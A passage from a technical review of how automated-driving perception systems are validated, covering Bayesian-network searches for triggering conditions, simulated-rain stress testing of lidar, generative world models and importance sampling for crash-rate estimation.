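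For those 33 scenes, the experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and what the vehicles were doing (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times. Eight entries were label errors, which are faults in the data rather than triggering conditions. The list has 90 entries, nearly three per scene, so the experts seldom linked a flagged scene to a single cause. They had no unflagged scenes for comparison, and heavy traffic in 20 of the 33 motorway scenes is weak evidence of a triggering condition unless heavy traffic is less common in unflagged scenes.

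The researchers therefore tested some of the candidates by changing the network, relearning its tables and counting the flagged scenes again.

| Change to the network | Variable tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | False negatives | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
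| Add vehicle activity | False negatives | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add type of road (motorway or urban) | False negatives | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Remove truncation | False negatives | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density was a modest discovery, because the data already had labels for it and the paper's introduction mentions it as a possible influence on lidar. A more surprising candidate was cars loaded on a trailer, which the experts noted five times. A car on a transporter is higher than usual and very close to its neighbours, which could plausibly cause errors in a network trained mostly on cars on the road. The data had no labels for such cars, so the researchers could not test this candidate, and it remains a "potential" triggering condition in the language of ISO 21448. It may also be harmless in practice, since a driving system that detects the transporter will brake whether or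 not it detects the cars on top.

### Whether traffic density causes the misses

The number of flagged scenes is a weak measure of whether a network has improved. The p-values rank each test case against the training data, so the scores average about 5% under any network as long as the test and training data are alike. Adding a condition only shifts the scores to other cases. In the toy example, the score of a missed hidden car rises from 0.56 to 0.79. The threshold for a scene with 14 cars is 0.7, so one such miss is now enough to flag the scene, even though the network has become more accurate. Comparing the probability each network assigns to the test data as a whole would be a more direct check.

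The results for traffic density are still suggestive. Traffic density and vehicle activity each have four possible values, so they enlarge the table for false negatives equally, yet they changed the count in opposite directions. The rejection of vehicle activity is less informative because nearly all the data came from motorways, where few cars are parked.

Another weakness is that the network used in the search has no variable for distance. The companion paper by Adee and colleagues divides the car's surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and shows that the system detected nearby cars better. Dense traffic might therefore matter partly because it changes how far away the cars in a scene are. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same work, analyses traffic density cell by cell and provides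 some evidence against this. In dense traffic, the system missed more of the distant cars but fewer of the close ones, so distance does not explain the whole effect.

Even a strong association can lead engineers to the wrong remedy. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show this with invented figures for a camera that misses 5.5% of objects overall. According to their tables, it misses only 4.8% of brightly lit objects, so brightness seems to help. But brightly lit objects occur mostly in sunshine, when the camera performs better anyway. To isolate the effect of brightness, they calculate what would happen if every object were bright and the weather (w) stayed as it was:

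P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ_w P(miss | bright, w) · P(w)

The word "do" marks an intervention, not an observation. The result is 5.85%, worse than the average. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened the images would raise the overall miss rate to 5.66%, but shifting dark and very bright images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

Weather is a confounder in this example, a common cause of the two things that seem related. The Bosch experts concluded that traffic density confounds the relationship between occlusion and false negatives, because dense traffic hides cars and also seems to make misses more likely in some other way. Adee applied the same kind of correction to cars largely hidden by other objects. In one cell, it raised the probability of a miss from 0.79 to 0.95. If the developers had set a limit of, for illustration, 0.8, they would have wrongly accepted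 the uncorrected value.

This change is in an unexpected direction. If dense traffic increases both occlusion and misses, the uncorrected figure gives dense traffic too much weight, so the correction should lower the figure. Perhaps dense traffic had the opposite effect in that cell, or the cell contained too few cars for a reliable estimate.

The arithmetic also can't rule out an unmeasured cause. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that traffic density may act through a missing third variable. Adding traffic density to the network can still help predict misses, and the thesis suggests that a car could measure traffic density while driving to estimate its lidar's current reliability. But to fix the weakness, a developer needs to know how dense traffic affects the points the lidar receives.

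### Searches that use vision-language models

Newer AI models can reduce the problem of missing labels for cars on trailers. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) label images for a list of conditions provided by experts, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Their software then searches for single conditions and pairs of conditions under which a vision model fails unusually often.

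CLIP sometimes labels pictures wrongly. If half the pictures it labels "hat" contain no hat, a model's trouble with hats looks smaller than it is. The researchers therefore check 60 labels for each condition by hand and use the results to correct the estimated error rates. They tested this on about 200,000 portraits of celebrities, in which a vision model had to recognise a person. For women wearing hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The corrected estimate can also be too high. For people with hats and no beard, it was 69% when the true rate was 51%.

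CLIP labels pedestrians in street scenes less reliably than people in portraits, because the pedestrians are often distant, partly hidden or dark in the image. The method can also test only the conditions on the experts' list. It could have tested the trailer hypothesis in camera images only if someone had already suggested trailers.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Apple, also automates that suggestion. A language model uses general knowledge and descriptions of sample images from the dataset to propose conditions that might cause failures, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model then rates from 0 to 1 how well each object fits the condition. The method keeps a condition if the detector's errors become more frequent as the rating rises. This resembles the Bosch procedure, except that models replace the experts in guessing conditions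 and also do the labelling.

On a benchmark of more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the driving dataset KITTI, the method reached a precision of 0.73 in its top ten results, compared with 0.63 for existing methods. But three researchers had defined in advance the weaknesses that methods had to find, and the benchmark replaces the detector's output with the correct answer for every object not covered by those weaknesses. It therefore measures how well a method rediscovers weaknesses that people have already recognised, and does not count the discovery of real but unlisted ones.

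Automated explanations can also make random errors look systematic. *VISLIX* (2025) instructs a language model to summarise a group of false positives and false negatives in three keywords that describe the surroundings and the main reason for the errors. The model must give three keywords even if the errors have nothing in common. Bosch's experts, by contrast, could answer that they saw no new condition, and did so for nearly half the flagged scenes in the false-negative test. Zhang and colleagues' check on the errors reduces this risk, but its main version searches many small groups of objects for the steepest increase, which makes chance findings more likely. Their stricter version requires a statistically significant correlation.

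### Conditions that the recordings do not contain

All these methods can find an unlisted condition only if it left traces in the recordings, an assumption the thesis states. Bosch recorded mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. The paper counts 199,645 data points from motorways and 863 from urban roads (0.4% of the total), but elsewhere it puts the whole dataset at around twenty thousand instances. The detailed counts add up to almost exactly ten times as many, so a missing zero may explain the difference, though the paper does not resolve it. On either figure, the urban data are too few to reveal much about driving in towns.

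The random split has a similar effect. Scenes recorded on the same stretch of road within a short time can end up in both the training and the test data, making the two sets similar. A low number of flagged scenes may then reflect this similarity rather than a complete list of conditions. Testing on recordings from another city or season would be harder for the network and more likely to reveal conditions missing from the list.

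Newer datasets cover a wider range of traffic. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 32,682 safety-critical events from 22.8 hours of drone video of six intersections in four Chinese cities, with labels for risk factors such as blocked views and narrow gaps. An event counts as critical if two road users would collide in less than three seconds if they kept moving as they were, or if one reaches a spot less than three seconds after the other has left it. About 40% of the interactions qualify, so many of these events are probably routine in busy traffic. The recordings are useful for testing prediction and planning, but they can't directly reveal lidar failures because they include no data from a car's sensors.

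Developers can at least keep track of where their data are thin. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimate a component's failure rate separately for each. They also calculate how uncertain each estimate is:

u = W / (n + W)

Here n is the number of observations in the situation, and W is a constant, typically 2 when the outcome is either success or failure. After 18 observations, the uncertainty is 0.1. With a single failure rate for all situations, motorway data could hide a shortage of urban data, which separate estimates would reveal. But the uncertainty applies only to situations that someone has defined, so an average could still hide failures to detect cars on trailers, just as average prediction scores can hide errors for towed vehicles.

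Adee and colleagues concede that they cannot show their network is complete, even after many rounds of the search. Estimating how many conditions remain unseen requires other statistics, based on how often new ones still turn up. The search can move a scenario out of area 3 only if a test car has already driven through it, the test has flagged it and an expert has recognised what was unusual. Driving more of the same motorway would do little to expose the car to new scenarios.

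## Stress testing perception and prediction in simulated bad weather

Simulation software can add rain to a recording from a dry day, so developers depend less than Bosch did on what test cars happen to record. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) added rain to lidar recordings, then searched for the most probable rain that would make a perception system lose a vehicle or badly mispredict its path. Their search method, adaptive stress testing, came from work on aircraft collision avoidance. It finds more failures than random testing, but those failures matter for safety only if the artificial rain affects a lidar roughly as real rain would.

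### The most probable path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing uses an agent, a program that learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent picks a disturbance, such as a particular set of lidar points to delete or displace. It needs no access to the inside of the system under test, only the probability of each disturbance and whether the run has reached a failure. For a disturbance a in state s, the reward is:

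R(s, a) = 0, if the system has failed

R(s, a) = log p(a), if it has not failed and the run continues

R(s, a) = −α, if the run ends without a failure

Here p(a) is the probability of the disturbance under a model of the weather. Its logarithm is negative, so every disturbance lowers the agent's total, and a less probable one lowers it more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in a failure has the highest total, provided that disturbances at different steps are independent. The constant α is a large penalty for a run without a failure.

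Suppose a run lasts three lidar sweeps, and the car ahead is turning out of view. In each sweep, the agent can choose a light, moderate or heavy disturbance, which have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The tracker loses the car after two heavy disturbances in a row or after moderate ones in the second and third sweeps. A single heavy disturbance is enough in the third sweep, when few points on the car remain. With α = 1,000, four of the possible paths score as follows.

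| Path | Outcome | Joint probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, heavy | Failure | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| Light, moderate, moderate | Failure | 0.0073 | −4.92 |
| Light, light, heavy | Failure | 0.0081 | −4.82 |
| Light, light, light | No failure | 0.729 | −1,000.32 |

The agent should settle on the third path. If α were only 3, the harmless path would have the highest score, −3.32, so the agent would learn to leave the system alone.

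The probability of failure is the total probability of all failing paths, so the best path's probability understates it. Even in this small example, the three failing paths in the table are together almost twice as probable as the best one, and a real run has vastly more failing paths. Adaptive stress testing therefore shows how a system can fail but does not measure how often it will.

Delecki and colleagues' agent uses Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of disturbance sequences, replays the scene up to 2,000 times and spends more replays on branches that have scored well. Each action is a random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices in the weather model. The same seed always produces the same raindrops, so the agent can return to a promising sequence and change only its last step.

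### Adding rain to a dry recording

The weather model is a program called LISA, which Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, built from the physics of light and water drops. The strength of the echo from an object with reflectivity ρ at distance R is, in arbitrary units:

P = ρ · e^(−2kR) / R²

The coefficient k measures how much light the rain removes per metre, and the 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. LISA deletes the point if P falls below the weakest echo the sensor can detect. An approximate formula that Kilic and colleagues use as a check gives a loss of about 13 decibels per kilometre in rain of 30 millimetres per hour. At that loss, a lidar with a range of 120 metres can detect a surface that reflects 90% of the light only up to 92 metres away. For a surface that reflects 10%, the limit falls from 40 metres in dry air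 to 36 in the rain.

LISA also places random drops in each beam. If the echo from a drop is stronger than the echo from the object, the point moves to the drop, which leaves a false point in the air and a gap on the object. LISA adds a random distance error to the remaining points, and this error grows as the echo weakens.

Kilic and colleagues point out that the model leaves out uneven clouds of particles. Spray behind a truck is such a cloud, and it hangs where a following car most needs to see. The program also doesn't simulate water on the lidar's cover.

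### What the search found in 123 scenes

Delecki and colleagues took 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. They tested a system with three modules in sequence. PointPillars, a neural network, finds objects in the lidar points and draws a box around each. A tracker called AB3DMOT predicts where each box will be in the next lidar sweep and matches that prediction with a new detection. CoverNet, another neural network, then rates a fixed set of possible paths for each moving vehicle.

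A tracking failure occurs when the estimated position is more than 2 metres off or the track is lost. A prediction failure occurs when CoverNet's five most confident paths all end more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Failures that also occurred without rain did not count. The researchers chose these limits themselves and suggest that manufacturers and policymakers set them in practice.

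For comparison, random search used the same rain model and the same number of replays, and kept the most probable failure it found. A third method, Iterative Salience Occlusion, uses the detector's internals to find the points that contribute most to recognising a vehicle, then deletes them. It does not simulate rain.

| Method | Rain (mm/h) | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Observations before the failure |
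|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 20 to 40 | Tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 20 to 40 | Tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search | 5 to 15 | Tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5 to 15 | Tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search | 5 to 15 | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5 to 15 | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |
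| Iterative Salience Occlusion | None | Tracking or prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |

In heavy rain, the agent found failures in 63 scenes and random search found them in about 31. The difference was smaller in lighter rain, with 39 scenes against about 27. The agent took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer and random search took 60, so giving both methods equal time would narrow the difference slightly. These counts are not failure rates for driving in rain, because a scene is counted even if only one of 2,000 random replays fails, which is a failure rate of 0.05%.

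In runs that counted both tracking and prediction failures, every failure was in tracking. CoverNet needs a track before it can predict a vehicle's path, and the rain tended to break the track first. In one scene from the prediction-only runs, a car waits at a traffic light while the vehicle on its left accelerates straight ahead. The added rain makes that vehicle's detected box appear to turn right, so CoverNet predicts that it will cut in, which might make a real car brake hard unnecessarily.

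A simpler experiment shows why it helps to search over sequences. The agent could delete points only from one turning vehicle, with a probability of 0.1 for each point, so each additional deletion made the disturbance nine times less probable. It found that deleting 15 points from the front of the vehicle in the third sweep turned the detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet then predicted travel in the opposite direction. Iterative Salience Occlusion deleted 112 points, some in every sweep, and the vehicle was never detected. The agent's sequence is "most probable" in an unusual sense, because it leaves most sweeps untouched, whereas random deletion at this rate typically removes a tenth of the points in every sweep.

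Delecki and colleagues also report that their failures involved removing very few points from the vehicle concerned, 0.04% in heavy rain compared with 8.1% for Iterative Salience Occlusion. But 0.04% is one point in 2,500, and a car in a 32-beam scan seldom has that many points. The figure may be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage. The correct value would then be 4%, close to the share of points that the rain changed in the whole scene, and the difference between the two methods would be about twofold instead of two-hundredfold.

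### From research software to a commercial truck

Four years later, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner for automated trucks. The team included engineers from Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the agent shifts the position at which the truck perceives the car. The typical error along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead. The researchers also changed the penalty for a run without a collision to −α − c·d, where d is the smallest distance between the vehicles and c is a constant. A near miss then receives a smaller penalty than a wide one, so the agent can detect progress towards a collision.

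Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, although it made a simple textbook driver model crash in 40% of its runs. The trained agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a network to generate noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs.

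The second method found fewer collisions than the agent, but they are more useful. Their average log-probability was −1,491, about the same as for ordinary random noise, while the agent's collisions averaged −2,870. The agent's collisions were therefore far less probable under its own noise model, even though the reward is supposed to favour probable ones. The agent also tended to repeat a pattern once it had found one, and it pushed the perceived car to the right just before impact without needing to. Of the second method's nine collisions, four were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can, and the other five were failures of the planner.

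Real perception errors often persist from one step to the next, as they apparently did with the towed pickup that Waymo's cars hit. A drop of water on a lidar's cover, for example, blocks the same beams in sweep after sweep. Warner and colleagues assume that errors are independent at each step, as do Delecki and colleagues. Warner and colleagues also argue that their noise model sets an upper bound, so a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation, but this is unconvincing when errors persist. An error of more than two standard deviations to one side has a probability of about 2.3% in a single step. Twenty such errors in a row have a probability of about 10⁻³³ if they are independent, but still close to 2.3% if an error usually persists once it starts. Both searches will therefore rank lasting errors far too low.

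Also, neither study tested the full chain from sensor data to planning. Delecki and colleagues tested perception and prediction without a planner, so no simulated car braked or crashed. Warner and colleagues did test a planner, but they used artificial position errors and no sensor data.

Other recent work applies fixed disturbances instead of searching for them. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that outputs a path and an explanation in words, on camera images from 1,996 real driving clips. They altered the images with two levels of fog, two changes of brightness and four levels of random noise. As noise increased, the average path error stayed within 15% of normal for longer at stop signals than in lane keeping. But when a disturbance changed the explanation, 11.8% of the cases at stop signals fell into the two most severe bands of path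 error, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that an ODD specification under ISO 21448 needs both a tolerance and a severity for each type of scenario.

The tolerances depend partly on the model's normal error, because the allowed margin is a percentage of it. That error was 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, so a 15% margin allows 37 centimetres of extra error at stop signals but only 20 centimetres in lane keeping. The difference in severity is not affected by this.

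### Simulated rain compared with real rain

Kilic and colleagues compared the average effects of LISA's simulated rain and real rain on three detectors trained on Waymo's public dataset. Ideally, they would have compared a simulated scan with a real one, using a scene scanned both dry and in rain with every object in the same place, but they knew of no public dataset that would allow this. They scored the detectors from 0 to 100 for average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections. LISA's rain lowered the scores by 28 to 32 points, while real rain in other scenes from the dataset lowered them by 16 to 22.

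LISA may therefore exaggerate the effect of rain, but the comparison did not control for the amount of rain. LISA's rain rates came from a distribution that appears to average 20 millimetres per hour, which is heavy, and the rates in the real scenes are unknown. The spread among simulators is more worrying. On the same data, one alternative simulator lowered the detectors' scores by only 5 to 8 points, while another lowered them by 48 to 53. A developer could conclude that a detector copes well with rain or hardly works in it, depending on the simulator.

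Detectors retrained on LISA's artificial rain gained 2 to 6 points in real rain, which is some evidence that the artificial rain is realistic. However, the program that exaggerated most raised one detector's score by 4.5 points, more than LISA did, so such a gain does not prove that the rain is realistic.

Rain machines come closer to the ideal test. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) pairs lidar recordings in artificial rain with simulated counterparts at 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour. But according to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), two showers with the same rate can affect a lidar differently if their drops differ in size and position. LISA derives drop sizes from the rain rate with a standard formula, so it can be wrong for a particular shower even if it is right on average.

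Simulators that learn from recordings of bad weather seem to do better than purely physics-based ones. *WeatherGen* (2025) reports closer matches to real data than physics-based programs achieve in dense fog, heavy snow and rain. In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct the lidar echo strengths in physics-simulated snow, then trained a detector on the result and tested how well it found cars in real snow.

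| Training data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 4,000 frames of physics-based snow | 4.1 |
| 4,000 frames of corrected snow | 6.0 |
| 2,000 real frames | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real frames and 2,000 of physics-based snow | 30.4 |
| 2,000 real frames and 2,000 of corrected snow | 37.7 |
| 4,000 real frames | 45.2 |

When added to real data, the corrected snow gave about half the improvement of the same number of additional real frames, and the physics-based snow gave almost none. Without real data, both were nearly useless. Part of that failure comes from the many other differences between the simulated and real streets. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that detectors also lose accuracy when they move between two real datasets from different cars and sensors. In the same paper as the snow results, Anand and colleagues report better results for rain, but their rain test set is itself simulated.

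When a simulator recreates a scene that a car has already recorded, the measured gap between simulated and real data can be very small. *RealEngine* (2025) found that planners' scores changed by only about 1% when simulated camera and lidar data replaced the originals. These are overall scores, though, so a scene that becomes easier can offset one that becomes harder. *SaLF* (2025) uses a stricter method. It runs the same driving software on real and simulated versions of 187 motorway sequences, then compares the detections and the end points of the planned paths for each sequence.

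### Simulated failures on a test track

Similar sensor data do not guarantee similar failures. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked failures directly in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* by repeating simulated tests with a real automated car at a test site in California. They built a detailed virtual copy of the site from lidar scans and photographs. In the tests, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and walked on. The simulation varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused.

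Of eight track runs based on tests that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe. The simulation was therefore a good way to choose which tests to run on a track. But with only eight runs, the true share of unsafe simulations that are also unsafe on the track could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. One test that was safe in simulation ended in a near miss on the track. None of these tests varied the weather.

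Deliberately harmful disturbances may carry over less well to the real world. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a self-driving car's behaviour in virtual and physical tests. It found that adversarial attacks, which change an image specifically to deceive a network, corrupted virtual images much more easily than real ones. The resulting failures did not correlate with those in the physical world, so the virtual tests overstated their number. Adaptive stress testing also looks for harmful disturbances, and its only protection against unrealistic ones is the term log p(a), which is no better than the weather model behind it.

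No published experiment has looked in real rain for the failures that Delecki and colleagues found. This would be hard because the failures depend on particular points disappearing in particular sweeps. A more practical check would be to group the failures, for example into turning vehicles that lose points at the front, and see whether the same group fails more often than others in recordings of real rain. Warner and colleagues took a step in this direction by extracting a few typical noise patterns from hundreds of simulated collisions. They tested the patterns only in simulation, where the patterns caused collisions again in every scenario.

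Failures that simulation misses are harder to count than false alarms, since nobody knows to look for them. LISA can't produce failures caused by spray or a wet sensor cover, so neither a longer search nor a better search algorithm would find them.

### World models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene looks and changes, then generates new sensor data. Older driving simulators draw each scene from hand-built objects or reconstruct it from a recording. Reconstruction works well near the original route but fails when the simulated car moves somewhere the real car's sensors didn't record. A world model fills in the missing views with plausible ones.

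In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced one based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that had trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate both camera images and lidar points in the format of its own sensors. Engineers control it in three ways:

- A written prompt sets the time of day or the weather, or describes an entire scene.
- A scene layout specifies the roads, the traffic signals and what other road users do.
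- Driving inputs move the simulated car, so engineers can test what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding.

The model generates most rare events from prompts. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, and a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof, which resembles the icy truck in the discussion of ISO 21448. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because the events happened, but the model still estimates the lidar data from flat images.

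Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of fidelity. It includes videos and calls the output "hyper-realistic", but neither establishes whether a perception system would fail in the same places on simulated data as on real data.

NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes two models that generate up to eleven camera views together with lidar. The slower model produces clips in advance, and the faster one can respond to a driving system as it drives. Both start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt and a layout with a box for each road user. The faster model uses 4 steps, while the slower one can use 35.

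| Measure | Slower model | Faster model |
|---|---|---|
| Requested weather visible, according to human raters | 90.9% | 81.0% |
| Video quality (1 to 3), according to human raters | 1.72 | 1.39 |
| Vehicles match the layout (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Cyclists match the layout (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pedestrians match the layout (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A video gets the lowest quality score, 1, if it is badly degraded or shows anything physically impossible, even briefly. The layout scores penalise both missing and invented objects. If the two errors are equally common, a score of 0.39 means that the automatic check finds only 39% of the requested pedestrians, though some of the others may be present but too small for it to recognise. A false negative in such a simulation is ambiguous, because the detector under test may have missed the pedestrian or the generator may never have drawn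 one.

NVIDIA also tested whether a weather prompt changes the generated lidar, using one motorway scene, ten kinds of weather and three random seeds for each. The word "rain" reduced the number of lidar returns by 26% compared with sunshine, mainly on the road near the car. Fog reduced it by 19%, mostly beyond 50 metres. Both patterns make physical sense, because a wet road reflects light away from the sensor and fog hides distant objects first. But a hurricane reduced returns by only 19%, less than rain did, and a storm reduced them about as much as drizzle. The network seems to have learned what wet weather usually looks like without learning how the amount of water affects the beam. NVIDIA did not compare these figures with lidar data from real rain.

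For the weather scores in the table, NVIDIA gave the slower model a "negative prompt", a description of what to avoid. Besides flicker and distorted limbs, the prompt lists dense fog, heavy rain and spray that severely obscure nearby vehicles. Excluding these conditions is reasonable for producing clear videos, but a stress test needs them, and the score of 90.9% does not cover them.

NVIDIA says separate validation is needed to show that the models are useful for testing a driving system. One way to start is to change only the simulator. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes an experiment that runs the same driving software through the same scenes, once with generated sensor data and once with data reconstructed from recordings. Any difference in driving then comes from the sensor simulation. But agreement would not prove that either simulator matches real driving conditions, because both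 could share an error.

*FlowSim* (2026) generates no images, which avoids the problem of unrealistic ones. It predicts the numbers that the perception network would have passed to the planner and runs the planner on those. This saves computing time and suits tests of planning, but it skips the perception step, where glare or rain causes errors.

### Generating what nobody recorded

The obvious objection to world models is that a network trained on recordings can't supply what nobody recorded. If no training video shows how a particular lidar responds to burning debris or blowing foam, the network has to extrapolate, and its output doesn't show which parts are extrapolated. A Waymo spokeswoman accepted a version of this objection for older simulators, telling TTNews that they are "constrained by the on-road data they collect".

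Waymo replies that its new model draws on much more varied data than its own fleet has collected, including videos of things test cars rarely encounter, such as elephants. The network can also combine things that appeared only separately in its training data, such as snow and a street lined with palm trees. This answers much of the objection, because many dangerous scenarios, such as a Cruise car's collision with an articulated bus, are new combinations of familiar parts.

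The reply is stronger for cameras than for lidar. Public video shows what an elephant looks like but contains no laser echoes from one, so the network has to transfer what it learned from images to a sensor that works differently. This probably works well enough for a large solid animal, because its shape determines most of the echoes. It is much less certain to work for a tornado, smoke or spray, where the echoes depend on the size and density of particles, which video hardly shows. Lidar is also most likely to fail in those conditions. NVIDIA's weak hurricane suggests the concern is real, although Waymo's model may do better.

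A generator could also share blind spots with the system under test. If both were trained on the same fleet's recordings, which show hardly any wheelchair users at dusk, the generator may only draw wheelchair users who resemble those few examples, which the detector has also learned to recognize. The detector could then pass the test but still miss wheelchair users who look different. Training on more varied video reduces this risk, and testing on recordings that neither network has used can reveal shared blind spots.

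Another difficulty is that an engineer has to think of an event, such as the elephant, before prompting the world model to generate it, so the model mainly helps with scenarios that developers can imagine but can't stage. But area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) also includes familiar situations that a system unexpectedly handles badly, as Waymo's did with the towed pickup. Generating thousands of variations on familiar scenes can expose such failures without anyone having to imagine them, as long as the simulated sensors respond realistically.

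Adaptive stress testing could automate some of the prompting, with an agent that chooses prompts and layouts instead of raindrops. It would still need a probability for each choice. Weather records give a reasonable estimate of how often it rains at 30 millimetres per hour, but there is no comparable source for how often furniture slides off a roof. If the agent used the world model's own probabilities, it would search for events that are common in the training videos, which probably overrepresent unusual events because people tend to film and share them.

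## Dense reinforcement learning: making simulated traffic dangerous and still measuring crash rates

Hard braking and cut-ins, unlike furniture sliding off a roof, are common enough in recorded traffic that researchers can estimate their frequency. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, use such probabilities to estimate how often an automated car would crash. They train simulated drivers to endanger the car under test, then correct the crash count for the added danger, a step that adaptive stress testing lacks.

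### Why plain simulation takes so long

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate many runs in realistic traffic and count the crashes:

P(A) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ P(A | xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from P(x)

Here A is a crash and n is the number of runs. Each x describes one run, including where the vehicles start and every manoeuvre the surrounding vehicles make. P(x) is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic. P(A | xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

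The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the number of crashes. Feng and colleagues want the estimate to be within 30% of the true value with 90% confidence, which takes about (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes. AV-I, one of the driving models they test, crashes about once in 6.3 million runs on a 400-metre stretch of simulated two-lane motorway. Observing 30 crashes would therefore take about 190 million runs, or 76 million kilometres, and the developers would have to start again after each software update.

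### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces ordinary traffic with more dangerous traffic, in which run x has probability q(x). Each crash then counts only in proportion to how likely the run would have been in ordinary traffic:

P(A) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ P(A | xᵢ) · W(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q(x)

W(x) = P(x) / q(x) = ∏ₖ P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

W is the weight of the run, sₖ is the traffic situation at step k, and uₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do in it.

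Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in sharply in one run out of 100,000, and the car under test crashes in a fifth of those cases. The true crash probability is then 2 in a million. If the simulation makes the driver cut in once in ten runs, sharp cut-ins are 10,000 times too frequent, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001. A thousand runs produce about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, and the estimate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, which is again 2 in a million. About 1,500 of these runs give the same precision as 15 million runs in ordinary traffic.

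Now suppose the car also has an unknown flaw that makes it crash once in a million runs when the other driver behaves normally. The true crash probability is then 3 in a million. The simulation has made normal driving slightly less common, so such a crash has a weight of 1.11, the same as 11,000 cut-in crashes combined. Nearly every experiment of a thousand runs will miss the flaw and give an estimate a third too low. About one experiment in 1,100 will include the crash, and its estimate will be about 370 times too high.

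The method is "unbiased" because its estimates would average to the true value over endless repetitions, but no single experiment of this size comes close to that value. The precision calculated from the runs does not reveal this error, because it reflects only the crashes that happened. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but "can also give infinite variance".

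The weight is a product over all decisions, so extreme weights are more likely in long runs with many vehicles. Ten vehicles deciding ten times a second for ten seconds make 1,000 decisions. If the simulation makes each choice about 10% too likely or too unlikely, the weights typically vary by a factor of 20 in either direction. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, say this growth in variance is why most earlier tests of this type covered only short scenes with few road users.

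In an earlier study from the same group, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by changing the behaviour of selected vehicles at a few moments and leaving nearly all the traffic unchanged. Every unchanged decision contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weights, so they stay manageable. But they wrote the rules for these changes by hand, which limited how long and complex the runs could be.

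### What "dense" means

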